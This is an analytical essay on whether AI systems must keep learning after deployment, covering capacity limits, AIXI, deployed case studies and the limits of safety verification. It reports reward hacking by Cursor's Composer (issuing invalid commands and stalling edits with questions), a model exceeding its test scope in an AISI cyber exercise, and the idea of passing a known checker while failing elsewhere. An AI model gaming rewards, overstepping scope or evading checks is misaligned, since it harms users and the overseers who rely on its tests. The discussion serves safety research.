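The tracker's lead grew as the programs gained more weights, although it should presumably have shrunk if limited capacity is why tracking works. Koop finds this slightly surprising and suggests that both programs were getting close to perfect play, where a small adjustment to the current game can decide who wins. Even the largest set of weights is also small compared with the board's roughly 847 billion possible arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty points.

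The tracker changed its weights during use but discarded them after each game. It needed nothing from outside except the current position, because it generated its practice games from the rules of Go. This is run-time search with temporary weights, and *Temporal difference search* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012) later presented Go programs of this kind as a form of search. A company could sell such a program and never update it without losing any of the benefit.

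Silver also combined the two methods and tested them on a larger board against the weakest setting of GnuGo, a free Go program. Silver's program won 5 per cent of its games with only permanent weights from earlier training, 18 per cent with only temporary weights, and 32 per cent with both. General knowledge therefore helped even a program that adapted to every position.

### Why the shortfall persists

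Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn these examples into a general framework. They judge an agent by its average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on how much computing it can do at each step:

$$\max_\pi \; \liminf_{T \to \infty} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to a limit on computation per step}$$

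An agent's history keeps growing, so an agent with a fixed computing budget per step can't reread all of it. Instead, it relies on a summary, called the agent state, which includes its weights and any notes it uses. In practice, the computing budget also limits how much information the summary can hold.

Under this objective, forgetting something does no harm if it never matters again, and can be acceptable even if it will matter, provided the agent relearns it quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare the second case to a person who has to relearn how to fill in the same tax form every year.

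The main example is a program that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own unchanging pattern. A large network learns both patterns and then has nothing more to learn. A small network that can store only one pattern does best by relearning the right one whenever the season changes. Since the world is the same in both cases, only the network's size determines whether learning ever ends.

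Researchers often measure progress by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of one that already knows what there is to learn. An agent with unlimited memory that repeatedly chooses between two biased coins can learn their biases ever more accurately, so its average regret shrinks towards zero. If useful information doesn't fit in an agent's state, some regret remains however long the agent runs.

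Kumar and colleagues divide the resulting prediction error into two parts. For an agent that makes the best possible use of what it stores, in a world whose statistics stay the same over time, the long-run error per step is

$$\underbrace{I(F;\, U_{\text{old}} \mid U_{\text{new}}, O)}_{\text{forgetting}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(F;\, O \mid U_{\text{new}})}_{\text{failure to take in new information}}$$

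Here F is everything the agent will observe from now on, O is its latest observation, and U_old and U_new are its state before and after that observation. The expression I(A; B | C) measures how much B helps someone who already knows C predict A.

Suppose the plant robot has room for only one component's repair record. If it replaces the record for component 7 with new information about component 23, and the old record would have helped later, the loss counts as forgetting. Deleting the old record does no harm if the owner has scrapped component 7. If the robot keeps the old record and ignores the new information, the loss counts as a failure to take in new information. The robot can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but it has too little memory to eliminate both.

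Persistent regret doesn't by itself prove that an agent should keep learning, because a frozen agent can have persistent regret too. Continued learning is useful if replacing old information with new reduces that regret. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) notes an exception to the case for continued learning, in a world where every part of the history is equally informative about the future. Suppose a coin's bias never changes and the robot can remember only 1,000 tosses. The latest 1,000 are no more informative than the first 1,000, so the robot may as well stop updating its record.

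Their definition of stopping is also very strict. An agent has stopped only when its whole state is frozen, including its memory. By that definition, the one-bit agent in the Black and White problem never stops learning, since its bit keeps changing. A language model with fixed weights that keeps notes doesn't stop either. The result that an agent in a big world must never stop learning is therefore compatible with fixed weights.

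The objective is also limited in practice because an average over an unlimited future ignores anything that happens in a finite period, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps gets the same score as one that starts well but is otherwise identical. They suspect that this matters less when agents have to keep learning, because slow learners then lose reward repeatedly. But a robot that will work for thirty years needs a policy that performs well over that period, and the theory doesn't give the loss from freezing the policy for that long.

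### An agent inside its world

Limits like these depend on how big a computer the designers buy, so a critic could object that a larger one would remove them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) answers this objection by putting the agent inside its world. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an endless grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have proved that patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a large enough patch of cells could run any agent program. Because the patch is finite and the grid is endless, the agent remains smaller than its world however much its designers enlarge it.

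The proof justifies the word "bigger", but it doesn't settle the dispute about capacity. It shows that no finite agent can produce every behaviour, yet a particular task may not require any of the behaviours an agent can't produce. For example, the plant is part of a universe far larger than the robot, but the best restart policy for 100 independent components fits in 88 bytes.

Lewandowski and colleagues therefore also propose something for the agent to maximize, which they call interactivity:

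$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a sequence. "Future" and "past" refer to the agent's own inputs and outputs. In the second term, the program can consult the past sequence. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple, and one that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

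They prove that the highest achievable interactivity rises with the agent's capacity, and that an agent trying to maximize it is suboptimal if it stops learning. Since no program can compute K in general, they replace it with prediction errors. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its own later behaviour. They run one copy of the predictor with frozen weights and another that keeps learning, and score the agent by the difference:

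$$\sum_{k} \Big( \text{error}_{\text{frozen}}(k)^2 - \text{error}_{\text{learning}}(k)^2 \Big)$$

The experiments have no outside world. The agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and learns to choose actions that a learning predictor can predict but a frozen one can't. Lewandowski and colleagues compared a standard nonlinear network for choosing the actions with a deep linear network, which has several layers but can compute only weighted sums of its inputs. The linear network kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. Adding layers raised its score a lot, and widening them raised it slightly. The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure.

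The networks had at most four layers and looked only ten steps ahead, and Lewandowski and colleagues say that instability in their training method may explain part of the gap. The result is still a warning that a network allowed to keep learning can stop improving because it loses its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Kumar and colleagues also saw this in their 2024 experiments with networks that predicted a cellular automaton. Some of those networks needed a correction that pulled their weights back towards the starting values.

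### A score that frozen systems cannot earn

In its practical form, interactivity clearly rewards learning by construction. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and their errors don't differ, so interactivity is, as Lewandowski and colleagues put it, "trivially zero". The part of the theorem about freezing the policy is less circular. Once the policy is fixed, its actions become regular enough for the predictor to settle on a good forecast, after which learning adds little. But this too is a loss of interactivity, which isn't the same as a loss of performance at a task.

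A frozen robot that kept every component working would score zero on interactivity, while one that varied its repairs in an elaborate wave could score well even as the plant broke down. The experiments support the same conclusion, since the winning network can't compute anything more complicated than a weighted sum. As evidence for step 4, interactivity therefore has the same weakness as Wang's definition of intelligence.

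This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark. Researchers who want to compare methods of continual learning need a problem on which it is a mistake to stop learning, and this one requires no outside data. Lewandowski and colleagues also speculate that an agent that can sustain a certain level of interactivity can learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns the most reward. If that were true, interactivity would measure a useful ability, but an agent wouldn't necessarily have to keep using that ability after learning a good repair policy.

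### When tracking wins

The examples suggest that tracking beats a fixed solution in an unchanging world under two conditions. Nearby situations must resemble one another, so that what the agent has just learned stays useful for a while. The agent must also be too small to hold the whole solution, or it could learn everything once and stop. If the black and white cells appeared in random order, the tracker would only be fitting noise. If the electricity program had room for both seasons, it wouldn't need to relearn either.

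The first condition is a matter of degree, because relearning takes time. Suppose the plant makes two products in turn, each with its own repair policy, and the robot can store only one policy. The right policy keeps 98 per cent of the components working, and a compromise between the two keeps 93 per cent working. While the robot relearns after a switch, the figure is 80 per cent. If relearning takes d hours and each production run lasts L hours, the tracker's average is

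$$98 - 18 \cdot \frac{d}{L}$$

Relearning beats the compromise only if it takes less than 28 per cent of the run. That is about 50 days if runs last six months, but less than seven hours if the plant switches every day.

The second condition depends on what counts as part of the agent. A robot with a disk could store both policies, load the right one when production switches, and lose almost no performance. A large AI system built as a sparse mixture of experts works similarly. It stores many networks and uses a small selecting network to choose which to run on each input. Kumar and colleagues point out that this design increases capacity faster than it increases the computation needed to run the chosen network, though the selecting network needs more computation as the number of experts grows.

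### Large models with long contexts and external storage

The first condition holds for much of what people do with language models. For example, a programmer who asks about one piece of software will probably ask about it again within the hour. The second condition also holds if it means only that the world contains more than the model can store. Kumar and colleagues add that a network's size can be misleading, because large networks typically use only a fraction of their raw storage to hold information from their data, while much of the rest helps training succeed.

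But a large model can also keep what it needs now in its context, the text it can take in at once. The context serves the same purpose as the one bit in the Black and White problem, but holds much more. It can contain the programmer's recent questions and the relevant files while the weights stay fixed. This combination of fixed weights and changeable context resembles Silver's best Go program, which used permanent weights for general knowledge and temporary ones for the current game.

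Kumar and colleagues grant that an external store of past examples can in principle grow without any increase in the computing budget. But they argue that searching a bigger store takes more computation, so the budget still limits how much of it is useful. The type of search determines how tight that limit is. If a robot's notes are sorted by component and type of failure, finding one entry among a trillion takes about 40 comparisons, and doubling the store adds one more. Finding every past case that resembles a new failure in some way nobody indexed is much harder, so the robot may miss a useful note.

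Lasting weight changes are therefore most valuable in fewer cases than the big world hypothesis suggests. The model must lack a skill because its weights had no room for it, be unable to get that skill from notes or context, and need it for long enough to justify the training. A plant that can run any 30 of its 100 components for a whole season might meet these conditions, since no disk can hold a policy for every combination. Even then, a robot with an accurate simulator could train a temporary policy at the start of the season and delete it at the end, as the Go program did after each game.

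The experiments used small models, so they don't establish how common such cases are for large ones. The model had a single weight in the Black and White problem and fewer than 200,000 in five-by-five Go, and the tests of interactivity used networks of up to four layers. A more informative test would compare two copies of a large model on a stream of work whose rules never change. Both would have a long context and a good store of notes, but only one would update its weights. To isolate the effect of capacity, researchers would also have to make sure that both copies had seen every relevant fact in training.

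## Missing information and a changing world

Suppose the plant robot ran on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. It could find the best policy for any plant instantly, and no hardness result would limit it. But it still wouldn't know which supplier's bearings the owner will buy next year, or what a warning light means if the light never came on during training. Computation can't supply facts that the data doesn't determine, so the robot would have to learn them after deployment.

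### Unlimited computing power

The standard mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards. Each program q starts with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so shorter explanations count for more. AIXI drops any program whose output disagrees with what it has seen. At time t it takes the action that promises the highest total reward up to some final time m:

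$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and U is a computer that runs the program q on the list of actions. The alternating sums and maxima cover everything that might happen and the best response to each possibility. No real computer can evaluate the formula, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish.

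Suppose one program of 100 bits treats the warning light as a sign that component 7 has failed, and another of 110 bits treats it as a sign that component 8 has. Both fit the training data, in which the light never came on, so only a new observation can show which is right. AIXI favours the shorter program by 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1. If the light then comes on and component 8 has failed instead of component 7, the shorter program is ruled out, however strongly AIXI favoured it before.

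A system can therefore need to learn after deployment even if no problem is intractable for it. Intractability also doesn't guarantee that a system must keep learning. Checkers generalized to boards of any size is provably hard, but the program that solved the standard game needs no further learning to avoid losing.

AIXI also shows that a system can learn without changing its own rules. Its formula stays fixed, and it learns by applying that formula to a longer history, like a frozen model with an unlimited context. A system that is missing information therefore has to take in new facts, but it doesn't have to change its weights. If the facts stay the same, the need to learn fades as the system learns them, so it lasts only if the world keeps producing new ones.

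### Four sources of change

Behdin and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation for deployed systems. They call a deployment "measurable" if the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find the best policy but still receives a reward signal it can learn from. Ride-sharing companies can count completed trips, for example, and a coding assistant's developer can count accepted suggestions. In such cases, they argue, the best agents never stop learning, because four kinds of change continue after release:

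- The agent's own actions change its environment. A system that keeps recommending the same kind of video changes what its users like.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations.
- The goal changes because the owner or a regulator wants something different.
- Situations arise that training didn't include. The most dangerous are rare disasters that the agent treats as impossible.

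They acknowledge that frozen policies have excelled at backgammon, beaten champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and controlled stratospheric balloons and fusion plasmas. In their view, these worked because the environment was stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was short or confined. They advise developers to ask whether the system still receives feedback, whether its performance falls if nobody intervenes, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three are true, freezing the policy gives up performance.

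The questions are more useful than the list because change doesn't always call for learning. Seasons repeat, so a robot trained on several years of data can store a winter policy and a summer one. An owner whose priorities have changed can tell the robot, if it understands instructions. Behdin and colleagues also point out that no agent meets the same history twice, since its history only grows, but this is equally true of the checkers program. Lasting weight updates are useful when the training data didn't cover a change and the system can't handle it by observing, remembering or reading.

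### What the case studies compared

Cursor Tab, the tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, is the first case study. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

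$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when that chance is above 25 per cent. The model trained in this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so nearly all the gain came from showing them fewer bad ones.

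This is good evidence that users' reactions are worth training on. However, Cursor compared the new model with the previous one, not with a copy of the new model that had stopped learning, so the figures don't show how much Cursor would lose by stopping. Cursor's training method also requires reactions to the current version of the model, and each update makes the earlier data stale. Behdin and colleagues attribute this constraint to the method, not to the problem, so the cycle of one and a half to two hours isn't evidence that programmers' needs change that quickly.

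Lyft's matching system estimates V(s), the amount that a free driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, imagine two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 am. One goes on to earn $300 and the other $150, so the value of being there is $225. After each trip, the system updates its estimate:

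$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

Here r is the fare, s′ is the place and time at which the trip ends, d is its length, γ is a discount factor and α is the step size. Suppose Oakland's current value is $225, and a trip from there pays $45 and ends where a driver can expect another $200. Ignoring the discount, the total of $245 is $20 more than expected, so a step size of 0.1 raises Oakland's value to $227. When Miami ran short of drivers on New Year's Eve, the estimates there rose above the previous week's, then returned to similar levels within days.

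Lyft tested the system for a month in 2021 by switching it on and off in alternating blocks of time. While it was on, requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13 per cent and rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year. But the old system neither updated its estimates nor considered where a trip would leave the driver. Other companies had already used systems that looked ahead in this way with estimates that stayed fixed for a week or so, and the experiment didn't include one. Behdin and colleagues credit the gains to continual updating, but some or all of them may have come from looking ahead.

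Their remaining case is robots trained in simulation, which often fail in the real world because the simulator gets friction, mass or lighting slightly wrong. Much of what the simulator gets wrong is unknown before deployment but doesn't change afterward. A robot that measures the friction of its own joints in its first week needs to measure it again only if wear changes it.

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, a period in which 25 product configurations entered production. The factory's machines generate too much data to keep, so a model has to learn each new configuration without the old records and without forgetting earlier configurations. Methods designed for this reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.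 This shows that how a model learns about new products matters. The comparison didn't include a model that stopped learning, though such a model would have had no data on the newer products.

### Rust and hidden mazes

Two small experiments do compare a learner with a policy that stops learning. Behdin and colleagues simulated a rod on a hinge, which an agent tries to hold upright by applying a twisting force. As the hinge rusts, friction increases. The rod's speed of rotation v changes like this:

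$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Big(\frac{3g}{2l}\,y_t + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,A_t - b_t v_t\Big)\Delta t$$

A is the force the agent applies, b is the friction, y describes the rod's position, l and m are its length and mass, g is gravity and Δt is the length of a step. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran it without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner when the hinge was clean, but with a rusting hinge they failed as the friction rose beyond what they had trained on, because they had never learned to push hard enough.

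Apart from their fixed weights, the frozen copies were handicapped because they had no memory and could observe the rod's position and speed but not the friction. An agent that remembers one step knows every quantity in the equation except the friction, b, so it can calculate b whenever the rod is moving. A frozen policy with this memory, trained on hinges with every degree of rust, could therefore adjust its force without updating its weights. This works only if the designers anticipated rust. If they didn't, the information really is missing, and the agent that keeps learning has an advantage.

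The same distinction applies to the maze problem that Abel and colleagues used to illustrate their definition, in which one maze replaces another without warning. Their experiment compared two agents on ten mazes. Each agent kept a table estimating how good each move was from each location, and moved at random 15 per cent of the time. One always adjusted its table by a tenth of the latest error, while the other gradually reduced its adjustments to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept adjusting earned more on average, a result Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

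An agent with memory that had practised in all ten mazes could instead store a table for each and use its first few steps after a switch to work out which maze it was in. It would have to learn a new table only if an eleventh maze appeared.

### Retraining and feedback

Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is also a learning rule. They object that engineers usually decide when and how to retrain, which limits the agent to what people know. They would prefer the agent to decide for itself, especially in places people understand poorly, such as other planets. Their position therefore challenges tested releases much less than their paper's title suggests. Even Cursor Tab, their leading example, improves through a series of releases that the company trains and rolls out.

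Whether retraining is good enough depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose a frozen robot's share of working components falls by c percentage points a day as the plant drifts away from the training data. The manufacturer releases a new version every L days, trained on data that is D days old at release. Compared with a robot that is always up to date, the average loss is

$$c\left(D + \frac{L}{2}\right)$$

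With a release every 90 days and data 30 days old, a drift of 0.01 points a day causes an average loss of 0.75 points. A drift of half a point a day causes an average loss of 37.5 points, which no owner would accept. If releases come every five hours and the data is five hours old, the faster drift causes an average loss of only about 0.16 points. A plant that changes quickly therefore needs fast updates, but these figures don't determine whether the robot makes them itself or receives them from the manufacturer.

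They also limit their claim to cases where trustworthy feedback exists. A robot vacuum cleaner gets detailed feedback in the factory but very little in a home, and an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a failing sensor. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a chatbot updated its weights after every user's feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist.

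Feedback can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code on its own. The company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the model, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the result before release. It can repeat this as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

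Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's team argues that such tricks are less likely to work with real users than in a simulator, but the engineers still had to change the training process both times.

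### A new science in the context window

Frozen models can also adapt through what they read and write. Behdin and colleagues grant that this may count as continual learning, but they consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough for an agent to explore and to trace results to their causes. Some AI researchers argue that no amount of context can replace changes to the weights.

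The argument starts with a program that teaches itself an Atari game over a million steps. Someone records the whole process, trains a transformer to predict the program's next move at each stage, and freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer may imitate the program well at any stage it has seen. But if both play on for another ten million moves, the program may discover strategies that appear nowhere in the recording, and the transformer would have to discover them too. An ideal learner like AIXI could do this, because the original learning program is among those it considers. A real transformer would have to simulate millions of weight changes while its own weights stayed fixed, and according to the argument, the only practical way to find the result of those changes is to make them.

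A second thought experiment applies this to language models. Developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject into its context. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student who works through the books for months changes her brain, so she comes to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first. The model has to rebuild all these ideas in a fixed number of layers each time it produces a word. It is therefore predicted to fail on any hard question that the textbooks don't answer directly. By the same reasoning, a group of frozen models isolated for a century, unlike a group of people, couldn't develop new sciences.

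Critics reply that a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass through its layers. It can write down an explanation of matrices, read it back, and build on it in the next passage, and further training could teach it to write explanations that suit the way it reads. Defenders of the argument answer that the model's notes are just another textbook, which it reads as a beginner every time. That seems too strong, because writing lets a model carry out a far longer calculation than one pass allows, and a good explanation can make an idea quicker to grasp. Experiments are needed to find out whether a good explanation can make a whole new science quick enough to grasp.

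*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes tests of Hope, a Google design in which different parts of a network update their weights at different speeds. The models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. When they learned from context alone, they lost the first language as they learned the second. When their weights updated at three different speeds, they did nearly as well as models that had learned only one language. The largest model in the Hope experiments had only about eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

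The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October are evidence against the argument. They go well beyond anything in the training data, and they probably came from a model with frozen weights. A defender could still say that the model combined familiar concepts in new ways without inventing any. That reply makes the argument hard to refute with ordinary successes, so the linear algebra experiment would be a fairer test.

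Even if the argument is right, the learning may be able to happen between releases instead of after deployment. A new science takes years to develop, and developers release several models in that time. Each new model can learn in training from the papers that people and earlier models have written, so its weights could stay frozen after release.

### How deployed systems adapt

Developers already use several substitutes for learning after deployment. In January 2026, the news site Transformer reported that frontier models' weights stay frozen after deployment. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database. Several companies offered context windows of one to two million tokens. Coding agents load files of standing instructions at the start of each session, and when a long task fills the context window, the system summarizes hours of work in a few thousand tokens.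 Composer is a partial exception because its weights change in response to use, but only with each new release.

These substitutes don't suit every kind of missing information equally well:

| What the system lacks | Example | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact | The supplier of a new bearing | A note or a line in the context |
| Which of several familiar conditions holds | The friction in a rusting hinge | Memory of recent events, if training covered the condition |
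| A pattern that is hard to put into words | When programmers want a suggestion | Retraining on their reactions |
| A large body of new concepts | A science that didn't exist during training | The next release, and possibly notes |

Researchers disagree about how much the last two rows matter. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to general intelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that this obstacle may be easier to overcome than it looks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems built with existing methods to become indistinguishable from human learners in this respect.

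Weight updates also have practical drawbacks. Training on new material can make a network abruptly lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce the loss by mixing old data with the new, or by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that giving each customer separate weights would make it harder for companies to save money by processing many users' requests together on the same weights. The post therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates that a company computes once and shares among many users, which it could test before release like any other new version.

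## What can be guaranteed before deployment

Step 5 of the argument from intractability is that guarantees given before deployment lapse if the system keeps learning, but whether they lapse depends on what they cover. If a safety inspector certifies the plant robot's policy as it stood in March, any later change to the policy voids the certificate. But a certificate for a lock that physically stops the robot from opening a drain valve stays valid whatever the robot learns, as long as the robot can't alter the lock.

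### Proofs, tests and safety cases

A formal proof derives a statement about a system's behaviour from a description of the system and its surroundings, and it covers every case in that description. Such a proof shows that the checkers program never loses, whoever it plays. Any such proof assumes that the description is right. That is easy to ensure for checkers, but for a plant someone has to define harm mathematically and describe how the valves, the pipes and the staff behave. The proof doesn't cover anything they leave out.

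Statistical testing needs no description of how the system works. Testers run the system many times and infer from the results how often it will fail after deployment. They have to assume that the trials are independent and resemble the real work, that they can recognize a failure, and that the system they tested is the one that will be deployed.

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can draw on proofs, tests and expert judgement, so it can address dangers that nobody knows how to define mathematically or test directly. It relies on its writers having thought of the important ways the system could do harm.

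### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose the robot gets through N independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

With 10,000 clean trials, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

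The robot makes 8,760 decisions a year, so a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean two or three failures a year. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any failure in a year is below 1 per cent, the testers would need about 2.6 million trials without a failure. A fast simulator could run that many, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

The bound also applies only to the system tested and to the distribution from which the trials came. Suppose a combination of faults occurs in one test hour in 100,000, and the robot fails in half of those hours. In other hours it fails once in 100,000. It then has an 86 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 trials. If the owner later switches to cheaper bearings and the combination occurs in one hour in 100, the robot will fail about 44 times a year, even though its weights have not changed.

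### A safety case and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a safety case about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Four further claims support the claim about misalignment, drawing on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained the current models, and direct assessments of them. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

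METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

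This matters for step 5 because a guarantee that depends on limited capabilities no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, even if no model learns after release.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case about AI that automates research, and originally found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

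### Frozen systems can still fail

Claude models have fixed weights during use, but they can still surprise their testers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In 43 runs, testers will almost certainly notice a problem that occurs a fifth of the time, but they have a 65 per cent chance of never seeing one that occurs 1 per cent of the time.

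A proof could in principle find such rare failures, but proving things about neural networks is hard too. Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs with certain weights and output the total, or zero if the total is negative. The three-valve formula that illustrated Cooper's proof can be turned into a small network of this kind. Let a, b and c be 1 if valves A, B and C are open and 0 if they are shut:

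$$u_1 = \max(0,\, 1-a-b), \quad u_2 = \max(0,\, a-c), \quad u_3 = \max(0,\, b+c-1)$$

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\, 1-u_1-u_2-u_3)$$

Each of the first three units outputs 0 if its condition holds and 1 if it doesn't, so the final output is 1 exactly when the valves satisfy the whole formula. If an output of 1 drains the tank, proving that the network never drains it means proving that the formula has no solution. A fast method for verifying every such network would therefore solve satisfiability.

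Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that finding an input that breaks even a simple safety rule is NP-complete for networks of this type. This is a worst-case result, like the planning theorems, and the team's program did check several safety rules for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each. Frontier language models are vastly larger, and nobody has a mathematical definition of most of what people want from them.

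### Rice's theorem and self-modifying systems

Some researchers claim that verifying safety is impossible in principle. They often start from Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every controller, whether it will ever drain the tank. For any program M, we can write a controller that runs M and then drains the tank if M finishes. This controller is safe exactly when M runs forever, so an algorithm that could check every controller correctly would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

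The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular controller, or from refusing to use controllers that come without a proof. A single pass through a frozen network always ends after a fixed number of steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, a computer could in principle try them all, though this might take longer than the age of the universe.

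In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a checker can in principle verify a fixed, finite system. But the paper claims that when a system modifies itself, no algorithm can determine from the safety of the present version whether the next will be safe, unless the system has stopped changing what it does. If correct, this would strongly support step 5.

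But the proof shows only that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a modification leaves its safety status the same, and this includes programs whose present status is unknown. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer at most the input 0. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe therefore knows that the modified version won't be. The only undecidable part is whether the present version is safe, so the claim about systems already known to be safe doesn't follow.

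A weaker claim holds for systems that may replace themselves with any program they write. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly check the behavior of every possible replacement. Developers can avoid this problem by limiting what the system may become, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges. Ordinary weight updates already impose one such limit, because they keep the network the same size.

The paper also proves that a system can fool any checker that looks at a finite set of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. The proof assumes that the designer knows which inputs the checker will use. If testers draw the inputs at random after the weights are fixed, the 3/N bound applies, and a system that fails often will probably fail the test.

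### Two more impossibility claims

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verification becomes intractable as AI grows more capable, just when society demands near-perfect safety. The central theorem is that, if P ≠ NP, checking whether a system's error rate is below a threshold is intractable in the worst case. But the proof only covers thresholds below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits the system reads. A robot that reads one bit from each of 40 components has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and an error on even one of them would put it over the threshold. The theorem therefore only applies to checking that a system makes no errors at all.

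Yao says that practical tolerances, such as one failure in a billion, fall within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. The proof implies the opposite, because the range shrinks as m, the number of bits the system reads, grows. Once a system reads 30 bits or more, one in a billion lies outside the range. Testing for such a rate would take about three billion trials without a failure, which is a large number but doesn't depend on m.

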